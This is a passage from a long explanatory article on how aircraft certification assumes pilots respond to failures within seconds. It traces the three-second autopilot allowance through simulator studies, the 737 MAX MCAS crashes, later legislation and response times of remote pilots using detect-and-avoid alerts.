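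The team also tried teaching pilots a short routine for moments of surprise, in which they calm down, observe and think before they act. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions, but tended to do worse at whatever needed immediate attention. Both results make sense given how much time pilots have in different emergencies. A pause of several seconds does little harm when an aircraft has lost its airspeed readings in cruise, but it would have used up most of the time the Turkish crew had after the stick shaker started.

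These experiments give good reason to make training less predictable. But they mostly show that pilots respond better, and a designer cannot use that to decide how many seconds to subtract from a response allowance.

### The errors that crews catch

Accident reports describe only the errors that people failed to correct, and nobody knows how many they do correct. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises a 2017 report in which NASA researchers wrote that no data showed how often pilots' actions prevent accidents, although anecdotal evidence suggested that crews routinely handle equipment failures.

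The 737's altimeter faults suggest how many errors pilots leave unreported. Investigators found 148 wrong altimeter readings on the accident aircraft over ten months and 1,143 flights, or about one every eight flights. Its pilots had reported only a few. Two crews met the autothrottle error on the two days before the crash, but neither wrote it down, because the fault did not recur on the flight home or could not be reproduced on the ground. Another airline had four pilot reports of such events on one of its aircraft, and after the accident it found 17 more in the flight data.

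Not all of these cases are evidence of good monitoring by the crew. Some of the false heights were too high for the display to show, and many had no effect that a pilot could have noticed. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers would have to separate the errors that people corrected from those that went away by themselves, and they often cannot do that with flight data alone.

The earlier losses of airspeed are better evidence, because every crew had to fly the aircraft through them. All 13 that BEA studied ended safely, but if the chance of losing control were one in five, 13 safe outcomes in a row would occur about 5% of the time. BEA also had to leave out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, because it had no report from the crew. Those pilots moved the controls as far as they would go, sometimes both at once, and set off the stall warning several times. The flight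 ended safely, but its crew resembled the crew of Air France 447 much more than the other 13 crews did.

A simulator avoids this problem, because the researchers know about every failure they introduce. In the NASA study, 36 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-800 from Denver to Albuquerque. They flew as a crew of two, with one of the two resting, or alone. The failures included unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak and runaway rudder trim. Even the pilots flying alone landed safely every time, but they dropped tasks, left out steps and had a significantly higher workload. Most rated flying alone with a failure as unacceptably unsafe. Like the pilots in the landing experiments of the 1960s, they were trained and had reason to expect trouble.

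When crews keep catching an error, manufacturers and airlines can start to believe it is harmless. Boeing reviewed two cases of the autothrottle error in 2004 and decided it was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. It relied on pilots in a similar way when it designed the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Air France had nine reports of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and found six more cases in its flight data after flight 447 crashed. Its safety staff interviewed most of the pilots who had reported the problem, and in autumn 2008 the airline concluded that it posed no immediate threat to safety. In April 2009 it decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s. The first new probes arrived six days before the accident, but flight 447 still had the old type.

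## The three-second allowance, from flight tests to the 737 MAX

Certification rules allow manufacturers to rely on pilots to catch errors. Under the American autopilot rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a malfunction must not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it hazardously off its path. But the rule "assumes that the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". It does not define "reasonable", but for most of a flight, regulators' guidance allows three seconds from the moment the pilot recognises the failure.

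### How the test works

The FAA circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (AC 25.1329-1C, 2014) divides the test of an autopilot failure into four steps. Engineers introduce the failure at the worst combination of weight, speed, altitude and power. The test pilot recognises it, waits for a set time, and then recovers by overpowering the autopilot or switching it off. A test pilot could act at once, so the wait simulates the slower response of an airline pilot who is less ready.

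For a runaway, the recognition point is when a pilot with no view outside would realise they had to act. The clue may be the aircraft's motion, an excessive bank or an alert, but movement of the control wheel or column alone does not count. Manufacturers should normally allow at least one second for recognition, and must justify any shorter time.

| Phase of flight | Recognition of a runaway | Wait before recovery | Total |
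|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | at least 1 second | 3 seconds | at least 4 seconds |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | at least 1 second | 1 second | at least 2 seconds |
| Approach | at least 1 second | 1 second | at least 2 seconds |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | at least 1 second | none | at least 1 second |

The shorter waits rest on the idea that pilots pay closer attention during a turn or an approach.

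Slow failures have no standard recognition time. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a sign that the pilot can be expected to notice, and the three-second allowance begins only when that sign appears. In cruise, the sign may be the alert that the aircraft has left its assigned altitude. On an approach, it may be the glideslope pointer moving one dot along its scale, or less than half a dot in smooth air. A slow failure could therefore continue for a minute before the three seconds begin. The important assumption for these failures is that the pilot will notice the sign at all.

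The allowance also affects how low the autopilot may fly. If a failure on approach doubles the usual descent rate of about 640 feet per minute, the aircraft drops another 11 feet below the glideslope for every second the pilot waits. Waiting three seconds instead of one would add about 21 feet to the drop, so crews would have to disconnect the autopilot at a greater height to keep the same margin above obstacles.

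The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has parallel guidance, AMC 25.1329. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), lists a paragraph in that guidance on pilot reaction time. The FAA had asked a working group to propose harmonised revisions of its autopilot rule and guidance (Federal Register, 1999), and EASA's *NPA No 18-2006* (2006) followed with a European proposal. The background to that proposal included a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the crew and the autopilot had worked against each other until the aircraft stalled.

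### Where the three seconds came from

The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) describes three seconds as an acceptable delay in past certification programmes for large aircraft. In those programmes, engineers counted from the aircraft's first response, which they measured with an accelerometer or other instruments. Airline pilots have no such instruments to alert them, so under the 1965 circular the count started when the pilot became aware of the failure. The circular kept three seconds for climb, cruise and descent, and one second for low approaches. It also introduced a one-second delay for turns, which the FAA had not previously specified as part of the tests.

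The FAA considered these delays long enough because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. The agency cited no measurements. Two years later, pilots in an experiment by Vreuls and colleagues missed many passive failures even though they were watching for them.

In a 1983 article on autopilot lawsuits, Cooling and Herbers wrote that no studies were available to support either the three-second or the one-second delay. Beringer and Harris, who quote them, also report that FAA staff suggested in 1996 that the data came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. If so, the study must have been done very early in the decade, because the figure had already been around for some time by 1965. In 2019, after the 737 MAX accidents, an international panel looked for supporting studies and also found none.

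A number chosen by custom may still be about right, so the next step was to time some pilots.

### Light aircraft: fast rolls and runaway trim

The FAA used the same three seconds for light aircraft, and in practice added one second for detecting an obvious failure. Beringer and Harris tested whether ordinary pilots could respond within those four seconds. In their first study, the autopilot rolled the simulated aircraft at 6 degrees per second, past the bank angle it was supposed to hold. The 29 pilots took between 1.8 and 107.1 seconds to disconnect it, with a median of 8.5 seconds and a mean of 16.5.

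These figures make the allowance look worse than it was. A certification test lets the pilot recover by overpowering the autopilot, and ten of the 29 did that before they disconnected it, so they began recovering before the recorded time. The 18 whose first action was to disconnect it are a fairer comparison. They took 5.9 seconds on average and 11.8 at most. Nine seconds would have been enough for about nine in ten of them, but four seconds is shorter than their average.

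| Failure in the first study | Rate | Mean time to disconnect, pilots who did so first | Mean time to disconnect, pilots who first overrode the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll past the target | 6° a second | 5.9 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Slow roll | 1° a second | 11.7 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Slow pitch | 0.2° a second | 17.7 seconds | 46.2 seconds |

The averages for slow pitch leave out the three pilots who never diagnosed it. Yet the late responses did little harm in this study. Only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank during recovery, and all the other recoveries stayed within the attitude and speed limits.

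Beringer and Harris also tested whether pilots respond faster on approach, which is the assumption behind the shorter allowance for that phase. Half the pilots had a pitch-trim runaway while climbing and half while approaching to land. The two groups' average response times did not differ significantly, so the researchers suggested that the FAA consider dropping the separate allowance for approach.

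The second study tested 24 pilots, 12 of whom held airline transport licences, on more dangerous failures. The pilots took 3.17 seconds on average to first respond to the runaway roll servo, and about nine in ten responded within 4.5 seconds. Four seconds was therefore roughly the right allowance for a violent failure with an obvious remedy.

The same pilots did much worse when the trim ran away nose-down. Thirteen of the 24 would have hit the ground or flown dangerously fast if the researchers had not frozen the simulator. At first the autopilot held the nose up against the trim, which hid the failure. The median pilot took 6.1 seconds to act. Pilots usually pressed the autopilot disconnect button, but this stopped the trim only while they held it down. To stop it permanently, they had to pull a circuit breaker, which took the median pilot 16.1 seconds. In one typical failed recovery, the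 nose went from 2.6 degrees above the horizon to 18 degrees below it in under seven seconds.

Half the pilots had an audible warning of the trim failure, but it made no visible difference. Of the 13 who failed to recover, seven had the warning. The real autopilot would have disconnected itself in a trim runaway like this, but the researchers left that protection out because some other autopilots lacked it.

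Two later FAA studies, AM-02/19 and AM-05/23, also tested private and other general aviation pilots. According to GAMA, the 2019 panel cited them along with Beringer and Harris as evidence that these pilots may take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond.

### Helicopters: moving the lever and finishing the job

When a helicopter loses all engine power, the pilot has very little time to lower the collective lever, which reduces the pitch of the rotor blades, before the rotor slows too far to recover. British rules in the 1990s assumed that a pilot would take one second or the normal pilot reaction time, whichever was longer, to respond to an engine failure in cruise. Designers commonly took this to mean one second, and used 0.3 seconds in other phases of flight.

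Chappelow and Smith (1999), in *Pilot Intervention Times in Helicopter Emergencies*, measured the delay for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. They timed military and civil pilots in three simulators, mostly during routine training, so most pilots did not know they were in an experiment. Their "detection time" is the time from the failure to the first movement of the control, which is a response time in the sense used here. They also recorded when the pilot finished lowering the lever.

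| Helicopter | Unrecoverable without action after | Mean response time | 90% of pilots had responded by | 90% had finished by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | 3.8 seconds | 1.07 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 4.42 seconds |
| S-61N | 10.0 seconds | 1.67 seconds | 2.53 seconds | 5.72 seconds |
| Super Puma | 5.4 seconds | 2.22 seconds | 2.95 seconds | 4.73 seconds |

The average pilot took more than one second to react in all three helicopters. Pilots recovered in 26 of the 30 Chinook power failures with a known outcome and crashed in the other four. The pilots who crashed did not notice the failure significantly later than the others, but they took longer to lower the lever. Three of the four hesitated or reversed the movement, and the fourth acted in time but let the helicopter get into an unusual position. An allowance that ends when the pilot first moves a control does not cover delays in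 completing the movement.

Another test showed how much attention affects reaction time. Sixteen S-61N pilots experienced the same automatic flight control failure, a sudden pitch-up, first while hovering and then in cruise. On average, they moved the control after 0.40 seconds in the hover and 1.59 seconds in cruise, although the first failure had given them a reason to be suspicious. A pilot corrects pitch continuously while hovering and feels any change at once, but has less reason to watch it in cruise.

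The researchers also tried to distract some of the Super Puma pilots with a minor electrical failure just before the engines failed. The average response time hardly changed, but the time by which 90% had responded rose from 2.95 to 4.82 seconds. This may mean that the distraction badly affected only a few pilots, though the evidence is weak because only 13 pilots were given the distraction.

Chappelow and Smith proposed allowing up to one second for a failure in something the pilot is already controlling closely, and up to three seconds for a less obvious failure. The pilot would then need about six seconds in total to complete the action. Chappelow and Smith accepted that one pilot in ten would be too slow, and they assumed that the pilot's hands would be on the controls. In the foreword, the UK authority agreed that the existing one-second delay was inconsistent with the results and called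 for a review.

### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If either of two sensors showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

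According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not, pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately retrim the aircraft to relieve the heavy force on the column, and would carry out from memory any procedure needed to deal with the failure. The assumption about retrimming came from the FAA's flight test guide.

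The few seconds allowed for pilots to respond in autopilot tests had also come to be applied to other systems, including MCAS, which was not an autopilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, reported on the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). As GAMA quotes it, the panel observed that manufacturers seemed to treat guidance for test flights as a design assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction.

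Boeing checked its expectations with pilots in an engineering simulator, and rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", a grade below "hazardous". The simulated failure was easier than a real one in two ways. Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating the fault that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other alerts that a bad sensor would set off. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet*, the assessment of pilots' responses also used a stabiliser speed of 0.20 degrees per second, although MCAS moved it at 0.27. Over four seconds, the stabiliser would move 0.8 degrees instead of about 1.1.

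Airline pilots also knew less than the test's designers. A description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, as a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS.

### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off, falsely warning of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times.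 The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

That crew kept responding for minutes, but each response corrected the latest movement without preventing the next one. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and turn off the motor with two cutout switches. But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, which could easily have made trimming seem to work.

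A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The captain moved the switches to cutout, turned them back on, and switched the motor off for good when the problem returned. The crew also worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes. Pilots could therefore find the solution without having read about MCAS, but this crew did so only after several movements, the first of which lasted 10 seconds.

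After the accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of the effects of a bad sensor and an instruction to leave the switches in cutout. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off and read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and a general caution alert came on. MCAS then moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against this movement about three seconds after it stopped, or 12 seconds after it started, though he may have pulled on the column earlier.

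He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them. This was the correct procedure, but it disabled the electric trim that would have relieved the force on the column. The recorder shows two brief uses of the electric trim about half a minute before impact, which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped. All 157 people aboard died.

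### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It compared the two crews' situation to that of Air France 447, whose pilots also had to find one cause behind a series of messages. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews did (AINonline, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

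The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers should reassess any airliner design that relies on an immediate and correct response from pilots, taking into account every alert the pilots might get. It also said the FAA should develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and use them to re-examine its own guidance. The FAA had been warned in 2002, when a joint study with industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design and called for better methods of predicting how people respond to failures.

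The Joint Authorities Technical Review addressed the time allowance more directly. Its findings, as quoted by GAMA, distinguish a test pilot who knows exactly which malfunction is coming and how to respond from an airline pilot who expects an ordinary flight. The panel cited the NASA experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, in which airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the emergency. It also pointed out that, however subtle the failure, a manufacturer has to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time is less than one second.

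The panel asked the FAA to base recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise and normal working conditions. It also asked for a review of a separate rule on handling an out-of-trim aircraft, which uses three seconds of trim movement. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the assumptions dated back decades and that FAA administrator Steve Dickson promised to review every recommendation.

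### How much of the allowance can be defended

The allowance makes sense as a flight-test convention because it holds every manufacturer to the same standard and makes test pilots wait when they could act at once. It is useful for comparing autopilots even if it doesn't match the average airline pilot's response time. The tests also catch some silent errors. FAA flight-test staff told Beringer and Harris about failures that the test pilot hadn't noticed until someone else pointed them out, sometimes after the aircraft had exceeded the limits. Those autopilots were refused certification.

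The measurements support the allowance for obvious failures. Most pilots responded to the runaway roll servo in about four seconds, and 90% of the undistracted helicopter pilots moved the correct control within three seconds. Beringer and Harris concluded that the guidance was adequate for failures that accelerate the aircraft sharply or that need only a simple procedure. They wanted more time for subtle failures, but acknowledged that these seldom take an aircraft past its limits within three seconds.

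A longer allowance would also restrict the autopilot's design. If light aircraft had to stay within 60 degrees of bank for nine seconds after a roll failure, the autopilot's maximum roll rate could be only about 7 degrees per second, not much more than the 5 it normally uses. The designer would need a weaker motor, or a monitor that cuts the motor off but risks false alarms.

These arguments do not support the way manufacturers came to use the figure. Making a test pilot wait three seconds before responding does not show that an airline pilot will respond within three seconds, or respond correctly. Even a test pilot's skill may not be enough. In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the House Transportation Committee describes a 10-second MCAS test scenario involving Boeing's own test pilot as "catastrophic".

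Lengthening the allowance from three seconds to six or nine would not have solved the problem on Lion Air 610 either, because the crew had several minutes and spent them countering one trim movement after another. Beringer and Harris saw much the same thing with runaway trim 20 years earlier, when pilots pressed the disconnect button and the trim continued after they released it. For failures like these, a manufacturer has to test whether pilots identify the cause, which requires giving ordinary pilots the whole failure, with all its alerts.

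### A law that depends on a future rule

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One of its provisions, *Pilot training requirements* (49 U.S.C. 44743), bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner unless the manufacturer has shown that its design accounts for "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts. The provision covers passenger airliners with 30 or more seats, and cargo versions of them.

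However, the ban starts only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under another part of the same act. That part ordered an expert review of the assumptions about pilots' responses, to begin within 30 days. The FAA must then issue any regulations needed to carry out the recommendations that its administrator considers necessary for safety. The act sets no deadline for these regulations, and the official text of April 2026 still makes the ban conditional on them.

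Congress was firmer about alerts, setting a rule that needed no further regulation to take effect. Since 27 December 2022, the U.S. Code has barred the FAA from certifying a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Applications made before the act are exempt. The rule addresses the confusing alerts that the NTSB had identified, but it does not require anyone to measure response times.

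In 2023 the human factors group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) recommended that industry develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times, including recognition and reaction. A manufacturer could still start from a standard figure, but would have to check it with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise. The group added that time is not the only factor, because the response also depends on the failure, the circumstances and the pilot.

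GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends that tests include pilots who resemble those who will eventually fly the aircraft, with a range of experience, languages and training. GAMA considers working airline pilots generally the closest match. The advice is voluntary, and GAMA acknowledges that a representative group can be difficult and expensive to find. A manufacturer that follows the advice still has to decide how slow a pilot the design must tolerate.

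Regulators have changed their guidance less than the 2019 panel wanted. Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to issue revised guidance on determining pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) was still the active circular for autopilots. EASA has kept its paragraph on reaction time in AMC 25.1329. Its guidance on cockpit design, AMC 25.1302, now describes how to assess crews in realistic scenarios, so manufacturers can test the assumed response times before any rule requires them to.

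## From the 2000s: remote pilots of a single aircraft

The three-second allowance assumes a pilot aboard the aircraft. By the mid-2000s, some pilots were flying aircraft in American airspace from the ground. In October 2005, US Customs and Border Protection began patrolling the Mexican border with a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, which pilots flew from a ground station at an Army airfield in Arizona. They had the same job as a pilot aboard, but received less information and received it later.

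### What distance takes away

A remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft roll, hear the engine's sound change or feel the control column move. The column's movement helped pilots in the Delft experiment notice icing. The remote pilot's view is also narrower, because a nose camera shows only what lies ahead. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, notes that a remote pilot cannot look out of the window to judge whether another aircraft is a threat, so the traffic display becomes the main source of information.

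The distance a signal travels sets a minimum delay on the data link. A radio signal covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so on a direct radio link almost all the delay comes from the equipment at each end. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and back down. The command and the returning video each make this trip, so the pilot waits nearly half a second to see the effect of a command, plus the time the equipment needs to process the signal and compress the video. Someone steering by hand with this delay tends to overcorrect, because the video does not yet show the effect of the last stick movement. Commanding a heading or an altitude and letting the autopilot hold it avoids this problem. Pilots using the Predator B's backup satellite link could control the aircraft only in this way.

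Half a second is short compared with the time people take to carry out a turn. In *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues describe the steps involved when an air traffic controller wants a remotely piloted aircraft to turn. The controller tells the pilot, who confirms the instruction, enters it and sends it to the aircraft. The controller then waits to see the turn begin. The paper cites an experiment by Askelson and colleagues in which these steps took up to a minute when pilots hand-flew a simulated Predator B.

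Bulusu and colleagues then simulated 100 flights arriving at a regional airport, up to half of them remotely piloted, with delays of up to two minutes. No aircraft came too close together when the delay was 30 seconds or less and fewer than 20% of messages were lost. With a two-minute delay and half the messages lost, 15 to 22 pairs of aircraft came too close. The simulation left out wind and onboard collision-avoidance systems, so the exact limits matter less than their rough size. Controllers plan far enough ahead to allow for a slow reply, but when a message is lost they have to start again with the aircraft closer together.

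### The wrong lever at Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, the border agency's Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a ground station with two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the Border Patrol agent who worked the camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on who was using the console. For the pilot, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut it off. For the camera operator, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there.

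At about half past three the pilot's console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera console instead. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching lever positions before the switch. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, and he left the lever in the middle.

| Seconds after the switch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Control passes to the second console, and the engine loses its fuel |
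| 4 | An engine-out warning appears on the pilot's display |
| 18 | The camera picture disappears |
| 51 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 74 | The aircraft starts a left turn |
| 126 | The ground station loses all data and video |

The warning came almost immediately, but the ground station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The display should also have shown a loss of engine torque and a warning about exhaust temperature. The pilot noticed the aircraft was not holding its altitude, but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too. A pilot aboard would almost certainly have heard and felt the engine stop, and would have looked at the engine controls first. This pilot also had little practice with those controls. He had 27 hours on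 the Predator B and 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match.

The pilot and the technician then deliberately cut the data link. They expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a pre-planned route until they could reconnect, but without an engine it could only descend. It also switched off the satellite link to save its battery, and its automatic ignition needed that link. An instructor arrived shortly afterwards and saw that the controls on the console were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low for the radio link to reach it, and it hit the ground about 17 minutes after the engine lost its fuel.

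The pilot had time to save the aircraft. The Predator B normally restarted its engine automatically when the lever was in the running position, so moving the lever forward in those first two minutes might have been enough. As on Air France 447, the crew quickly knew that something was wrong but never found out what. A longer response allowance would not have helped, because they were trying to fix a frozen screen.

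The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom the agency required to be in the room when he flew. It also listed as a factor the repeated console failures, 16 of which were logged in less than five months. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists its recommendations, several of which would have made up for some of what the pilot lost by not being in the aircraft. The NTSB recommended that the agency have the manufacturer prevent accidental engine shutdowns and provide adequate visual and audible warnings of critical faults, ranked by how urgently the pilot needed to know of them. It also wanted a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, either by satellite or by the aircraft itself.

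### Timing the response to traffic

Pilots aboard have to watch for other aircraft and keep out of their way. Remote pilots do this with a detect-and-avoid system. Sensors find nearby aircraft, software predicts conflicts, and a display alerts the pilot, who chooses a manoeuvre and sends it. The aim is to stay "well clear". In Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are within 450 feet vertically, are going to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and are less than about 35 seconds from being that close. For two aircraft a distance *r* apart and closing at a speed *c*, the approximate time left before they are within a distance *D* of each other is

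***t* = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* × *c*)**

If *D* is 4,000 feet and the aircraft are closing at 500 feet per second (about 300 knots), this reaches 35 seconds when they are still 3 nautical miles apart. Losing well clear is therefore much less serious than a near miss.

In the mid-2010s NASA ran a series of simulations to find out how much warning a remote pilot needs. In all of them, timing began at the alert, so the times do not include how long the sensors took to find the other aircraft.

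In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, 12 military pilots responded to 261 alerts. They took about 19 seconds on average to start entering a command. They sent their final command after an average of 42 seconds with a basic display, which showed only where other aircraft were and how much of a threat they posed, and 34 seconds with an advanced display, which also recommended a manoeuvre and let the pilots test others. (The text of the paper gives the difference as almost 14 seconds, but its averages are about 8 seconds apart.) The advanced display helped the pilots decide what to do about a threat but did not help them notice it sooner, since most of the time saved came after they had started entering a command.

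| Simulation | Alert or display | Mean time from alert | Clock stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 12 pilots | Basic display | 41.8 seconds | Final command |
| First, 12 pilots | Advanced display | 34.0 seconds | Final command |
| Third, 16 pilots | Corrective alert | 24.0 seconds | Final command |
| Third, 16 pilots | Warning alert | 14.1 seconds | Final command |
| 2018, 15 pilots | Caution only, urgent threat | 12.6 seconds | First command |
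| 2018, 15 pilots | Spoken warning added | 8.9 seconds | First command |
| 2018, 15 pilots | Spoken warning and red symbol | 8.1 seconds | First command |

*NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016) gives the times for the third simulation. A corrective alert gave the pilot time to agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control first, while a warning alert required the pilot to manoeuvre at once. Talking to the controller accounted for the extra 10 seconds. Pilots were faster than in the first simulation, but NASA had changed the alerts, displays and procedures in between, so the faster times cannot be attributed to any one change.

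Mueller and colleagues compared four displays in this third simulation. With alerts but no guidance, pilots lost well clear through their own actions in just under 20% of encounters. This fell to 6% and 4% with the two displays that drew coloured bands around the aircraft's symbol to mark headings that would lead to a conflict. Some of the mistakes the bands prevented were unrelated to reaction speed, such as turning back towards the other aircraft too early after avoiding it.

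When the first alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, 40 of 75 encounters ended in an actual loss, mostly because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late. Beyond 20 seconds, extra warning made little difference. None of the losses became a near mid-air collision.

In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) tested 15 pilots on the most urgent threats, which set off their first alert 15 or 25 seconds before the loss of well clear. One group got only a caution, another also heard "Maneuver Now", and the third heard the words and saw the other aircraft's symbol turn red. Pilots who saw the red symbol were less than a second faster, which was not a statistically significant difference. But they lost well clear in 15.5% of these encounters, compared with 40.8% for those who only heard the warning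 and 47.1% for those who got only the caution.

The red symbol showed almost no benefit in response times, but it seems to have changed what pilots did first. Pilots with only a caution called air traffic control before manoeuvring in 76% of urgent encounters, those with the spoken warning in 42%, and those with both in 12%. Of the 79 losses that the researchers attributed to the pilots, 60 followed such a call. The groups were small, and two pilots who kept trying to resolve encounters by climbing or descending caused most of the other losses in the group with the spoken warning.

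### From response times to alert times

A committee of RTCA, the body that drafts American avionics standards, used NASA's results to decide how early the alerts should come. The timeline that Shively and Fern present works backwards from the loss of well clear. It allows about 30 seconds for the aircraft to manoeuvre, 15 for the pilot to respond and 10 for the conversation with air traffic control:

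**30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds**

The draft standard therefore put the corrective alert 55 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, or about 90 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The same timeline set the required range of the aircraft's radar at roughly 6 to 8 nautical miles. The timeline also includes an unspecified amount of latency.

The warning alert comes 25 seconds before well clear is lost. A pilot who needs 15 seconds leaves 10 for a manoeuvre that may take 30, so the warning can prevent some losses but cannot replace the earlier alert. The 15 and 10 seconds are also close to the averages that NASA measured, so many pilots will take longer and leave the aircraft less than its 30 seconds to manoeuvre. This is tolerable because another layer of protection remains after well clear is lost.

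### When the aircraft avoids the collision itself

On airliners, that layer is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. If a collision is close, it issues a "resolution advisory" telling the pilot to climb or descend. *Human in the Loop Simulation Measures of Pilot Response Delay*, by Consiglio, Wilson and colleagues, gives the expected pilot response time under TCAS II procedures as five seconds.

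Remote pilots can respond to an advisory quickly enough, at least when they are ready for it. In a small NASA simulation, six pilots of uncrewed aircraft and four commercial pilots took 3.56 seconds on average to send the command after an advisory. Consiglio and colleagues found that airline pilots in simulated cockpits could be slower than this when they had to decide for themselves. The 48 pilots in their study got alerts about conflicts that were usually six to ten minutes away. On average, they took 15 seconds to ask the computer for a solution, 10 to review it and 7 to carry it out, a total of 32 seconds. For a few conflicts that appeared late, the total was about 21 seconds. Urgency and the number of decisions left to the pilot each explain part of the difference between 32 seconds and less than four, and both seem to matter more than the pilot's distance from the aircraft.

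Even if remote pilots can respond within five seconds, many uncrewed aircraft climb slowly, which is a reason to let them act alone. ACAS Xu, a newer collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, can command the autopilot directly. It typically specifies a climb of 1,000 feet per minute, compared with 1,500 for an airliner using TCAS. At those rates, the uncrewed aircraft needs 18 seconds to gain 300 feet and the airliner needs 12. Each second of delay reduces the uncrewed aircraft's separation by about 17 feet, so a five-second response reduces it by 83 feet and half a second of satellite delay by 8.

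An automatic manoeuvre still works when the pilot responds late or not at all, or when the link fails just as the pilot needs it. These are stronger reasons for taking the pilot out of the sequence than the delay, which would hardly justify it alone.

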